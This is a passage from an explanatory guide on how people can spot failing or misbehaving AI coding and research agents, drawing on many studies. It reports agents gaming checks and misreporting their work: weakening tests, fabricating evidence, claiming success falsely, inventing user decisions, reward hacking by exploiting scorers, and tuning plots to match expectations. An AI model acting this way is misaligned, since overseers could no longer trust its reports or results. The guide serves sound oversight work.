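Each of these edits can have an honest reason. If the requirement has changed, the old test checks for the wrong behaviour and somebody has to update it. An agent may also switch off slow tests for a few minutes while it tracks down a fault. A supervisor who sees this can't know whether the agent will switch them back on, so it is worth checking again at the end.

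Timing may help tell these cases apart. Zhao and colleagues studied a related kind of cheating and found that in 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence to support a claim of success. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point from which the run never recovered. If agents tamper with tests for similar reasons, a disabled test after a string of failed fixes is more worrying than the same edit at the start of a run.

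### Forgetting earlier decisions

An agent that has lost track of an earlier decision goes back to a design the developer has already rejected, repeats a mistake after a correction, or deletes a file it had said it would keep. The harness may have dropped the decision from its summary, or the decision may be buried in so much other text that it has little effect on what the model does next.

Kim and Yegge recommend stopping the agent and asking what it is working on. The answer can reveal that the agent has lost an instruction, but an agent can also recite a rule and then break it. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.3% of episodes to lost context and 36% to a failure to follow a clear instruction. They could not determine the cause in another 27%, so forgetting may account for more than 4.3%.

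An agent may also depart from a decision for a good reason, such as finding that a library does not support the agreed design. It should then explain the change, and a supervisor who finds no explanation has reason to object. Sometimes the developer has forgotten that they gave the instruction in a different session, which this agent never had access to.

### Acting before reading

Some agents start editing within their first few actions, or name the cause of a bug before opening the file that contains it. They have usually treated a plausible explanation as confirmed. Tang and colleagues attributed 11% of all episodes and 41% of wrong diagnoses to premature action.

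Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that tried to move into a project's folder, but the command failed without an error message. The agent didn't check which folder it was in and built an entire website in the wrong place. The mistake happened at step 2, but the first visible sign came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder wasn't a project.

Such delays are normal. In half of the 1,184 failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, while the first visible sign typically came around step 16. A supervisor who waits for an error message will often be too late. Knowing what the task requires, as the person who wrote the request already does, makes a failing run easier to recognise. Zhao and colleagues gave a language model partial traces and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. The model recognised 18% of such cases when given only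 the name of the task, and 29% when also given the requirements. For errors where the agent had ignored a requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%.

An early edit can also be sensible, because the request may name the faulty line or the agent may have read the file earlier in the session. File reads can be hard to spot. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7 in two harnesses. In Claude Code, the model used the dedicated reading tool for 90.5% of its file reads. In a more generic harness, it used that tool for only 5.5% and relied heavily on shell commands. A supervisor who looks only for the reading tool would wrongly conclude that the agent in the generic harness had hardly read anything.

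Agents that read first do succeed more often. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 19 agents on the same 500 programming tasks. The later an agent tended to make its first edit, the more tasks it solved (a correlation of +0.68, on a scale from −1 to +1). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78), and those that spent more time on testing and other checks solved more (+0.50).

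But these correlations compare different agents, and the better agents mostly ran on stronger models. Each agent also had fixed habits. Claude 3 Opus, for example, started editing immediately on every task, however complex. So the order of actions may help a developer choose an agent, but it is much less useful for telling whether a given agent's current run is going wrong.

### Running unusually long

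A supervisor needs to know how long runs usually take to recognize an unusually long one. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the median turn took about 20 seconds and 90% finished within a minute and a half, but one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

The normal length of a run also depends on the model and its settings. On the same 110 tasks, Badertdinov and Golubev found that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions and Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 31.3 actions at its lowest effort setting to 54.4 at its highest. The additional actions were mostly exploration and reading. The agent also inspected the state of the project after its last edit in 67% of runs at the highest setting, compared with 13% at the lowest. A developer who has just raised the effort setting can expect longer runs, which may well be more careful.

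An agent's failed runs tend to be longer than its successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found differences of 12.6% to 82.5% across three agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern in all 19 of their agents, with differences of 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, those that solved it took more steps on average (44.0) than those that failed (39.6).

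Both results make sense when task difficulty is considered. Any given agent takes longer on hard tasks and fails more of them, so its failures are long. On a single task, the agents that persist and check their work are often the ones that solve it. Neither comparison quite fits a supervisor watching one agent on one task, who wants to know whether this attempt is going worse than another attempt by the same agent would.

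*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) could test this because its 147,002 traces included many repeated attempts at the same task. The researchers paired a successful and a failed attempt by the same agent, then checked whether a predictor could pick the successful one from the early part of the trace. The predictor used counts of repeated commands, errors, edits, test runs and files inspected. After 20,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), when nearly all runs were still going, it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. A small language model that read the trace itself also scored 50%. In the largest dataset, the count-based predictor improved to 56% after 60,000 tokens, but by then only 23% of the runs were still going.

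Other researchers have reported scores of 85% to 94% for predicting failure. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) explains how such scores can arise. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, succeeding nine times on the first and once on the second. A predictor that always predicts success on the first task and failure on the second will score 90%. But it gives every attempt at the same task the same rating, so it can't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

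This also affects how to read results on run length as an alarm. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested stopping runs based only on the number of steps. With Qwen3.6-27B and a target false alarm rate of 5%, this caught 20% of the runs that would have failed. Allowing 25% false alarms caught 51%, and about half of the alarms were then correct. Run length is somewhat informative, but these tests also mixed easy and hard tasks, so many of the hits may only show that the task was hard.

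A long run on a task that seemed easy suggests that the task is harder than the developer thought and that the result deserves a closer look. It is weaker evidence that the agent has gone wrong. These studies also define failure as not solving the task, so their figures on run length would not show when an agent solved a task quickly but broke an instruction.

The negative results suggest that a bad feeling about the pace of the first few minutes deserves little weight on its own. An experienced developer might still do better than chance, because the predictors used simple counts or a very small model, while a person who knows the project may notice that a particular edit makes no sense.

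### Why some developers start again

Developers who see one of these signs can correct the agent or start a new session. Correcting seems like less work, but it leaves everything the agent has tried in the conversation, including the wrong diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. Kim and Yegge advise clearing the context if an agent keeps forgetting its instructions, and opening a new session with a simplified problem if it gets stuck debugging.

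Beck started again in a less obvious way when the agent got stuck on his third attempt, which was in the programming language Rust. He had the agent write the same library in Python, which places fewer constraints on the programmer. Once that version was fairly solid, he told the agent to erase the Rust code and translate the Python into Rust, so it could retry the difficult part with a working example to follow.

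Restarting an agent seems to achieve little by itself. Wang and colleagues restarted runs that a trained monitor had flagged as likely to fail. Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of the tasks without restarts and 66.8% when the flagged runs started again from nothing. When the new run could also inspect the old edits and choose whether to use them, the figure rose to 71.8%, though this took more computation. Giving the new run a summary of the old attempt worked less well, because the agent then tended to repeat the same faulty reasoning. These results suggest keeping the useful code from a flagged run and discarding the conversation.

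Restarting can even make results worse if the budget is limited. Srinivasan and colleagues gave each task a fixed number of tokens, and in 216 of the 224 configurations they tested, letting the first attempt continue solved more tasks than restarting, at a lower average cost. But each new attempt got the same request as the old one. A developer who restarts has usually seen something go wrong and can rewrite the prompt to prevent it, so restarting by hand may work better than it did in these tests.

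Correction can also work, especially for loops. Nanda and colleagues built a system that sends the agent a short note when it detects misbehaviour, such as a reminder to stop rereading a file that hasn't changed. Among runs that needed one such note, the agent stopped the behaviour and made progress in 94% of cases involving reasoning problems such as loops, and 88% of those where it had strayed from the instructions. A language model judged this from the next 15 steps, so it's unclear whether the agent went on to finish the task properly. Wang and colleagues found that automatic advice during a run raised a weaker model's success rate by 4.2 percentage points but lowered a stronger model's by 3.2 points, perhaps by disrupting an approach that would have worked.

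### Trouble that carries over to the next session

A new session clears the conversation but leaves the project as it was. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of a breakdown in a session was 0.519 if the previous session in the same repository had one, and 0.336 if it didn't.

The same kinds of problem also tended to recur from one session to the next. In pairs of consecutive sessions that both contained breakdowns, if the first had malformed commands, they were about four times as likely in the second as they were overall. Faulty code was 1.6 times as likely if the first session had it. Malformed commands often come from a mismatch between the agent and the computer it runs on, such as a wrong file path, which a restart doesn't fix. The developer has to correct the path or add a line to the standing instructions.

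Because the study relies on complaints, part of the carry-over may come from developers who object readily in every session, and part from repositories that are harder to work on. Even so, a developer who has just had a bad session has good reason to watch the next one more closely and to look for a cause in the project before blaming the conversation.

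## Warning signs in the finished code and the agent's report

When a run ends, the supervisor reviews the agent's report and the diff. Agents tend to report success whether the run went well or badly, so the claim alone is little evidence of how the work went. The useful cue is a mismatch between the agent's claims and the trace or the behavior of the running software.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

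In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with records of the agents' work. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went further than the records supported, and 57 reports contained three or more such claims. The researchers did not count a claim merely because the agent had skipped a test, but they did count small errors, such as a wrong total. Including small errors helps explain why their figure is much higher than the 1.8% of sessions in which Transluce found severe overselling.

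They also sorted 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then corrected or withdrawn.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating what the work achieved | 69.3% | The agent raises a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promises the user every result, but the page still requests 100 |
| Misreporting an observation | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending tasks when the folder contains 10 |
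| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presents one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
| Crediting work to the wrong object or version | 8.3% | The agent calls a new fix "deployed and healthy", but the health check describes the previous version |

A claim could have more than one problem, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. The cases come from complaints that Tang and colleagues collected, so they include only false claims that users noticed.

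Many of these false claims came with real work and passing tests. One developer wanted an agent to update a pull request (a set of proposed changes awaiting review). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the main repository instead of the contributor's separate copy, which the pull request tracked. The developer questioned the report because the pull request's page still showed conflicts.

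Agents sometimes express certainty about something they never checked. Another agent in the same study rebuilt a plugin, tested that it started, which took 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it should now start normally. But the test had used a mock, a simple stand-in for the real program, and the plugin still hung when the user tried it in the real one. An agent can also check its work and then keep editing. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, describes four reports in which agents vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output, but that program differed from every version the agent had run.

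Other reports leave out an error. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study ran a code checker but kept only the lines of output containing "Checked", then reported "All clean." The checker can print that line even when it has found problems, and a later run did find a formatting error. An agent may also leave out something it did. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares each agent's final message with its command log, partly to find destructive commands that the agent never mentioned.

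The most blatantly false reports describe things that never happened. In one case from Transluce, an agent received sixteen empty answers to its questions and recorded its own choices as the user's decisions. After each empty answer, the agent named in its reasoning an option the user had supposedly chosen, and later agents were meant to treat the recorded decisions as settled. The user, who had seen no questions, asked where the answers had come from, and the agent admitted that it had made up the decisions.

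The user didn't need technical skill or the trace to catch this, because the claim was about their own actions. If the agent had invented a test result, the user would have had nothing to compare it with. Users in Yang and colleagues' cases also noticed problems by comparing the report with something they could see for themselves. One asked how a list of 6 pending tasks had grown to 14 when the agent had added only 4. Another restarted a server and got the same database errors that the agent had claimed to fix.

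A precise report is easier to check than a vague one, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. In one report that Transluce examined, the agent stated that 256 tests had passed and 8 had not run, which matched the output, but the agent that miscounted the pending tasks was just as precise.

After a user objected, resolving the problem took a median of three user messages and 5.6 minutes of agent time. In a tenth of cases it took more than 32 minutes, partly because the agent often had to finish the work as well as correct the report.

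### Greenblatt's account and the objections to it

In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a harsher account in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based on his own heavy use of agents. He describes agents that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. His observations come mostly from using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large or hard-to-check tasks.

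In one example, Greenblatt wanted an agent to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. In another example, an agent ran a script to set up new computers, saw errors showing that the script had failed, and reported that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure only when trying to use the machines.

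He also noticed that agents rarely expressed doubt about the quality of their work. They avoided end-to-end tests and preferred narrow ones that were likely to pass. But when he asked an agent directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not.

A developer commenting on Greenblatt's post reported a similar problem. Several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something, called the newly failing test a "pre-existing failure" and moved on, almost never checking whether the test had failed before. That phrase is a useful cue because the supervisor can check the claim by running the test on the old version of the code.

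An employee of an AI company made the most detailed objection in a reply to the post. They accepted the observations but thought that Greenblatt's way of working, in which agents attempt very difficult tasks alone and review themselves, produced more of this behaviour than most people see. They also attributed the behaviour to learned habits, since the agents did not seem to mislead people strategically and usually admitted their mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, and had already warned in the post that ordinary programming under close supervision would produce far fewer such problems.

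*Low-Cost Assays* supports that caveat. It gave agents small repositories in which a shortcut would look like a finished job. Each of the 14 set-ups had 12 runs. Most had no runs in which the agent both took the shortcut and reported success, and two set-ups had two such runs each.

Other readers argued that the agents might be unable to do the work, or that people in large organisations also play down their mistakes. One objected to Greenblatt's remark that a colleague who behaved this way would seem pathologically dishonest. This reader argued that nobody calls a hundred junior developers dishonest if each makes the same mistake once, and that a new agent session may be more like a new junior than one colleague who keeps repeating the mistake.

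These objections matter when judging what the behaviour implies about the models, but much less when a supervisor is deciding whether to accept a piece of work. A bigger limitation is that the post describes one person's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, and doesn't count how often the problems occurred. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks that were similarly demanding for the models of the time.

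It is worth asking the agent whether it has finished everything, since this takes only a few seconds, but the answer needs checking too. Greenblatt made an agent print a sentence confirming that it had completed a checklist, and it sometimes printed the sentence without completing the checklist. An accusation may also produce a false confession. In *Low-Cost Assays*, Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with a user's false claim about the project every time, while Claude Code never did. A neutral question, such as which parts of the request remain undone, is less likely to suggest an answer.

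### Tests that changed along with the code

An agent can weaken a test so that it passes while the fault remains. Such edits are easier to see in the finished diff than in a scrolling log, but a changed test file alone is weak evidence of tampering. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an experiment with four coding agents, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task called for new tests.

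The experiment therefore also included checks for narrower signs, such as a marker added to skip a test, or new code that passed the agent's tests but failed the original ones. Neither appeared. A supervisor can also run the original tests on the new code. If one fails, either the agent has broken something or the requirements have changed, and the supervisor usually knows whether they have.

A mock can also hide a fault without any change to the existing tests. One developer described an agent that invented external services and then wrote mocks of them. The tests passed because the code and the mocks both assumed the services existed. A reviewer could have caught this by checking whether they did.

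It is unclear whether agents write worse tests than people. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) counted test smells, features of test code that often cause trouble later, in pull requests from agents and from people. Agents introduced fewer smells overall than people when adding tests, but more when modifying existing ones. The result for modified tests was only just statistically significant, and there was no significant difference between individual test methods. This gives a supervisor slightly more reason to read changed tests than new ones.

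### Errors that the code hides

Some faults are easy to miss because the program continues as if nothing had gone wrong. When an operation fails, most languages raise an exception, an error signal that stops the program unless some code handles it. Code that catches the exception and does nothing useful with it is said to swallow it:

```python
def save_order(order):
    try:
        database.write(order)
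    except Exception:
        log.warning("could not save order")
    return "saved"
```

If the database is down, this function still returns "saved". A customer would see a confirmation for an order the shop has no record of. A test with a working database will pass, and so will a test with the database down if it only checks that the program doesn't crash.

A default value can do similar damage. If a program can't fetch an exchange rate and uses 1.0 instead, it will produce a plausible but wrong price. But defaults and caught exceptions are often sensible. An online shop that can't load its product recommendations should probably show the page without them. The reviewer needs to ask what would happen if the operation failed, and whether anyone would find out.

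*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) turned this concern into an inspection framework for AI-generated code. Its 15 checks look for code that hides failures, such as swallowed exceptions, success messages after a failed operation, and tests that cover only cases where everything works. Software runs 13 of the checks, and a person must do the other two.

Parris compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 human-written files in the same languages and of similar size. The scanner found 1.8 times as many serious problems per file in the AI files (0.435 against 0.242). The difference was clearest for exception handling, with 263 failures in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. The counts were nearly equal for fallback values scattered through the code (33 and 35), and the human files had more problems with unsupervised background tasks (96 against 80). The comparison suggests that AI-written code swallows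 more exceptions, but not that it hides more failures behind defaults.

These results depend partly on which files were sampled. In an earlier comparison of 300 files from each group, Python showed almost no difference. The human TypeScript files looked worse than the AI ones until Parris removed one file that accounted for 22 of their 32 serious findings. Parris matched the later files by language and size but not by purpose, and code that uses databases or networks naturally handles more exceptions than other code.

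The scanner also flags patterns that are not always faults. Parris notes that some are acceptable in context, but does not report how many of the flagged ones were real defects. In one file, the scanner marked seven checks as failed, while a language model marked all seven as passed. Parris blames the model for overlooking hidden failures, but the scanner may equally have flagged harmless code, and only a person reading the file could determine which was wrong. The framework is therefore more useful for choosing which code to review than for deciding whether to reject a change.

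Parris suspects that training encourages this kind of code, because people rate a program that crashes lower than one that returns a wrong result. That is plausible, but comparing finished files can't test it.

### Unrequested changes, duplication and needless complexity

Existing tests rarely catch extra code, because a new package, a redesigned helper function or an additional setting can leave everything they check unchanged. Tests that the agent writes for its own addition will show that the addition works, but not that anyone wanted it. One way to review a large diff is to go through the changed files and ask which part of the request each one serves. Tang and colleagues give examples of agents whose code would fail this review, including one that turned a small database change into a full migration workflow and another that added checks for data the program had already validated.

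Duplicated logic passes tests because both copies work at first, but problems start when somebody fixes a bug in one copy without knowing about the other. An unfinished conversion like the one Greenblatt described leaves such duplication behind. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents' pull requests scored 0.287 on a measure of redundant code, compared with 0.153 for people's. Traditional code measures showed little difference between the two groups.

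Tests don't catch needless complexity because they check what code does, not how easy it is to read. But some complex-looking code is necessary, and a reviewer new to the project may not know which unusual case a strange condition handles.

Researchers often measure such problems by counting code smells, features that suggest code will be hard to maintain. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) compared Java programs written by four language models with reference solutions. The models' code had 63% more smells on average, from 42% more for Falcon to 85% more for Codex (an early code-writing model, not the current agent). The gap was larger for complex tasks. But the reference solutions came from textbooks and highly rated Stack Overflow answers, a higher standard than everyday professional code. The models are also old, and they solved individual exercises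 without the tools an agent uses to read a project and test its changes.

More recent evidence from real projects is mixed. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared 2,645 pairs of pull requests for code that sets up servers and cloud services. Agents introduced smells in 10.4% of their pull requests and people in 10.3% of theirs, and the kind of task mattered more to the result than whether an agent or a person did it.

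A supervisor already knows that an agent wrote the code and mainly wants to know which parts are faulty. Even a large difference between agents and people would not show this. To find out, researchers would have to compare agent-written code that has a given smell with agent-written code that doesn't, and see which caused more trouble.

### Recognising machine-written code is not finding a fault

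Many reviewers believe they can recognise AI-written code on sight. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) examines how developers discuss this in 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News. "Slop" is slang for low-quality content mass-produced with AI. Some developers pointed to signs such as emojis in code comments, a comment for every step, a wordy style and unusual characters. Others relied on a general impression. One said that after five minutes with a pull request of one or two thousand lines, they could tell that AI had written nearly all of it. Another complained that a comment "smells like AI but I just can't prove it".

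That impression may well be tacit knowledge, but we can't tell from these posts how accurate it is, because nobody checked the guesses. The researchers found the discussions by searching for "ai slop", which mostly turns up posts by people who are already annoyed. The posts also date from 2025, and a developer can now remove most of these signs by telling the agent not to use emojis or explain every line.

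A reviewer who recognises code as AI-written still doesn't know whether it works. An emoji has no effect on how a program runs, and a wordy comment may describe good code. An agent's code can also look just like the rest of the project and still charge the wrong price. The 185 exception-handling failures in Parris's human-written files would be just as unsafe if an agent had written them. Reviewers who treat "this looks like AI" as the test for faults will reject sound work and miss faults in tidy code.

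The same discussions contain better cues for actual faults. Developers described agents that added a delay to hide a timing problem, switched off type checking for a value to silence an error, or deleted a method instead of fixing it. In one pull request, an early exit skipped most of the user permission checks. A reviewer can explain what is wrong in each case without knowing who wrote the code.

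Reviewers can still use authorship as a clue to how much attention the code has received. One developer in Baltes and colleagues' study felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found some support for this worry on GitHub, where developers share and review code. They found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while 21.5% of people's pull requests lacked an independent review.

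Over 50% of agents' merged pull requests in mid-2025 had not been reviewed by a person. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that the comparison between agents and humans can reverse depending on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. That developer may have read the code carefully, but is also the person most likely to have believed the agent's report.

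The researchers also used 3,100 blog posts and forum threads to build a theory of how agents affect code review. Its central idea is that agents can make software better or worse, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review. The theory is a set of hypotheses based on what practitioners argue, and the researchers acknowledge that AI may have written some of the posts.

### Checking "all tests pass"

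Suppose an online shop accepts expired discount codes. A developer asks an agent to fix the bug, and it reports, "Fixed. All tests pass." An experienced reviewer might check the claim in this order.

1. **Find the test run in the trace.** This takes seconds, and if the agent never ran the tests, the claim has no basis and the rest of the report deserves less trust. The reviewer finds a run with 42 tests passed and one skipped.

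2. **See which tests ran, and when.** The command covered only the checkout folder, and the agent edited the discount code again afterwards. The result therefore describes some of the tests on an earlier version. The reviewer runs the whole suite on the final code, and 310 tests pass, with one skipped.

3. **Read the changes to the tests.** This comes before reading the rest of the diff because a passing result means little if the agent has weakened the tests. The agent has added one test and left the others alone. The skipped test has had its skip marker for a year, so it is not a sign of tampering.

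4. **Check that the new test can fail.** The reviewer runs it on the old code, where the bug still exists. It passes there too, so it can't detect the bug. It turns out to use a mock discount service that rejects every expired code, whatever the shop's own code does. In an example from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, an agent wrote "All tests passing" without having changed the faulty file at all.

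5. **Read the new code and ask what happens when something fails.** Passing tests give little information about situations they don't cover. The agent's code asks the discount service for the expiry date and treats the discount as valid if the service doesn't respond. No test covers that case.

6. **Try the feature in the running shop.** Tests can pass on code that customers never use. The reviewer enters an expired code on the basket page and still gets the discount, because that page has its own copy of the discount logic, which the agent didn't find.

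By the second step, the agent's claim about the tests was true, but the bug was still there. If the shop is easy to start, the reviewer could try an expired code first, since the shop accepting it would confirm the bug immediately. If the shop rejected the code, the other steps would still be worth taking, because one test with the discount service running wouldn't show what happens when the service is down.

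## Warning signs in the results of research agents

A developer who doubts a bug fix can try it out, as the reviewer did by entering an expired discount code, but a research result often can't be checked this way because nobody knew the answer before the agent started. Rerunning the agent's code may only reproduce the same wrong number. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of derivations, points out that in theoretical physics even numerical agreement doesn't establish that the argument behind a result is valid.

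Research mistakes can also look like success. If test data leaks into training, for instance, the score can go up, which is what the supervisor was hoping for, whereas a fault in a checkout page usually makes the page worse and customers complain. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared the improvements that agents claimed in 119 research runs with the logged results, and found that only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real.

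Finished papers have similar problems. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that the original scientists proposed. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check, in which a single violation was enough to fail. Of those, 90 didn't match their code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never done. Pass rates varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Astra, which was also the judge, had 11 of its 15 papers pass, while six of the nine agents had none. The verdicts also depend on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a second model regraded 30 of the papers and passed 12, whereas the original judge had passed 6.

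### Results that are too good for the effort

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips). Sakana said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The people who investigated included a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels, according to Import AI's *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025).

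The claimed hundredfold gain was a good reason to check the new program. Specialists have spent years tuning the routines that PyTorch relies on, so a gain that large suggests the program may be skipping some of the work.

Checking an agent's output doesn't always reveal misbehavior. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel. METR compared the kernel's output with a known correct answer. o3's kernel searched the running software for the answer that the scoring system had already computed, and returned it. The output was correct, so only someone who read the code could see that it did no calculation.

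Newer models have done this too. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had found in any publicly tested model. The model exploited faults in the test setup, obtained solutions it was not meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of these values reliable.

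METR detects such behaviour partly by looking for abnormally high scores, according to BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses. The agent's reasoning can also reveal it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study by Thaman in which the reasoning contained an explicit rationale in 72% of such episodes. Supervisors who see only a summary of the reasoning may miss this rationale.

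An experiment in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) gives some idea of how well this cue works. Two systems that automate the whole research process, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, had to find a method for an invented task, learning a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so even a perfect method should have scored only about 80% or 70%.

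In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it generated itself, and the final papers sometimes didn't mention this. The researchers had suspected that it might have trained on the test data, but it had not. The two systems also replaced the supplied data in three other runs, but it was hard to tell from the scores, because two were at most one percentage point above the ceiling and one was below it.

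Four of the seven runs with substituted data scored above the ceiling, which should have been impossible, and none of the other 33 runs did. Luo and colleagues knew the ceiling only because they had set it, so few supervisors could detect substituted data as well this way. In ordinary research, a supervisor has to estimate the ceiling from experience, for example from knowing how noisy the labels in such a dataset usually are.

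### Plots that look exactly as hoped

In *Vibe physics* (2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes in detail how he supervised a research agent. He guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the debris from particle collisions, using only text prompts. The aim was to correct the predicted distribution of this debris at a point where the standard approximations break down. He deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself.

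After three days he had a 20-page draft, and it soon looked professional, with plots that matched expectations. When he read it properly, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the actual errors. A later plot of the prediction with an uncertainty band looked just as he would have hoped. He had asked for the band to combine three sources of uncertainty, but Claude had decided that one was too large and dropped it, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

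Smoothness is a weak cue by itself. Measured or simulated points normally scatter, so a lack of scatter is suspicious, but a theoretical curve often should be smooth. Schwartz's final plot, which he confirmed with many cross-checks, looks similar to the fake one, so a reader could not have told from the pictures alone which was sound. The fake plot's suspicious appearance was still a good reason to ask how Claude had made it.

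### Derivations that skip the hard step

The most serious error in Schwartz's project was in the formula that the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz didn't notice the problem right away and needed hours to confirm it.

Other gaps were easier to see. In the draft, Claude asserted without a derivation that low-energy radiation changed the measured quantity in direct proportion to its energy. When Schwartz had Claude start again from first principles, the relation turned out to be quadratic. When asked to verify its formulas, Claude produced documents with coefficients that weren't in the paper and justified them by a "standard" consistency condition. Schwartz eventually added a standing instruction against using phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" to skip steps.

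Such phrases are convenient cues because anyone can search for them. But physicists also skip routine algebra in their own papers, so a skipped step matters mainly when the result depends on it. Finding such a step takes some knowledge of the field.

The standard checks of the field worked well. One is to see whether a new formula gives the right answer in a limit where that answer is already known. Each such check revealed bugs. Claude needed about five minutes for one that might take a student two weeks, but Schwartz had to tell it which checks to run. He also had GPT and Gemini go through the calculations, and the models caught each other's errors. Agreement among all three was a good sign, but he still found a few places where they had all missed the same terms.

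### Agreement that appears only after a hint

Schwartz noticed that if he pressed Claude for long enough, it would give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not that answer was justified. An agent's agreement is therefore weak evidence once the supervisor has revealed what result they expect.

But an agent may also change its answer because the supervisor is right. When Schwartz told Claude that one part of its key formula was wrong and needed a new derivation, Claude produced one, recalculated the results and got them to work. In a real correction, a change in the calculation explains the change in the answer. If only the conclusion has changed, or a parameter has a new value for no stated reason, the agent has probably just repeated the supervisor's guess. Supervisors can avoid much of this problem by keeping the expected value out of the prompt.

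Pressure to finish can have a similar effect. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) put research agents in situations that tempted them to complete a task dishonestly, and found fabrication or misrepresentation in 34.2% of 231 runs.

### Metrics, baselines and data that change midway

A supervisor should check whether the final table uses the same measure of success and the same baseline as the plan. If either has changed, the original comparison may have come out badly. Luo and colleagues tested for this kind of switch by defining two equally valid measures and corrupting the test data so that one looked better than the other.

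Tests of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 showed no sign that either system chose the metric that made its results look better. When one of the two metrics came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, whether or not it gave the better-looking result. When the other came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often ignored both and used something else. A switched metric is therefore a good reason to ask for results on the original metric, but it is weak evidence about motive.

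Agents also do less than the task requires. In 21 of the 64 traces that Lee and colleagues read closely, the agent ran fewer experiments than required, chose an easier comparison or narrowed the aim, without permission. Human researchers narrow their projects too, often for good reasons such as cost, so a supervisor needs to see the change and the reason for it.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 results that the records did not support. In 47 of these, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the proposed method's. Another reported a standard deviation as the average error.

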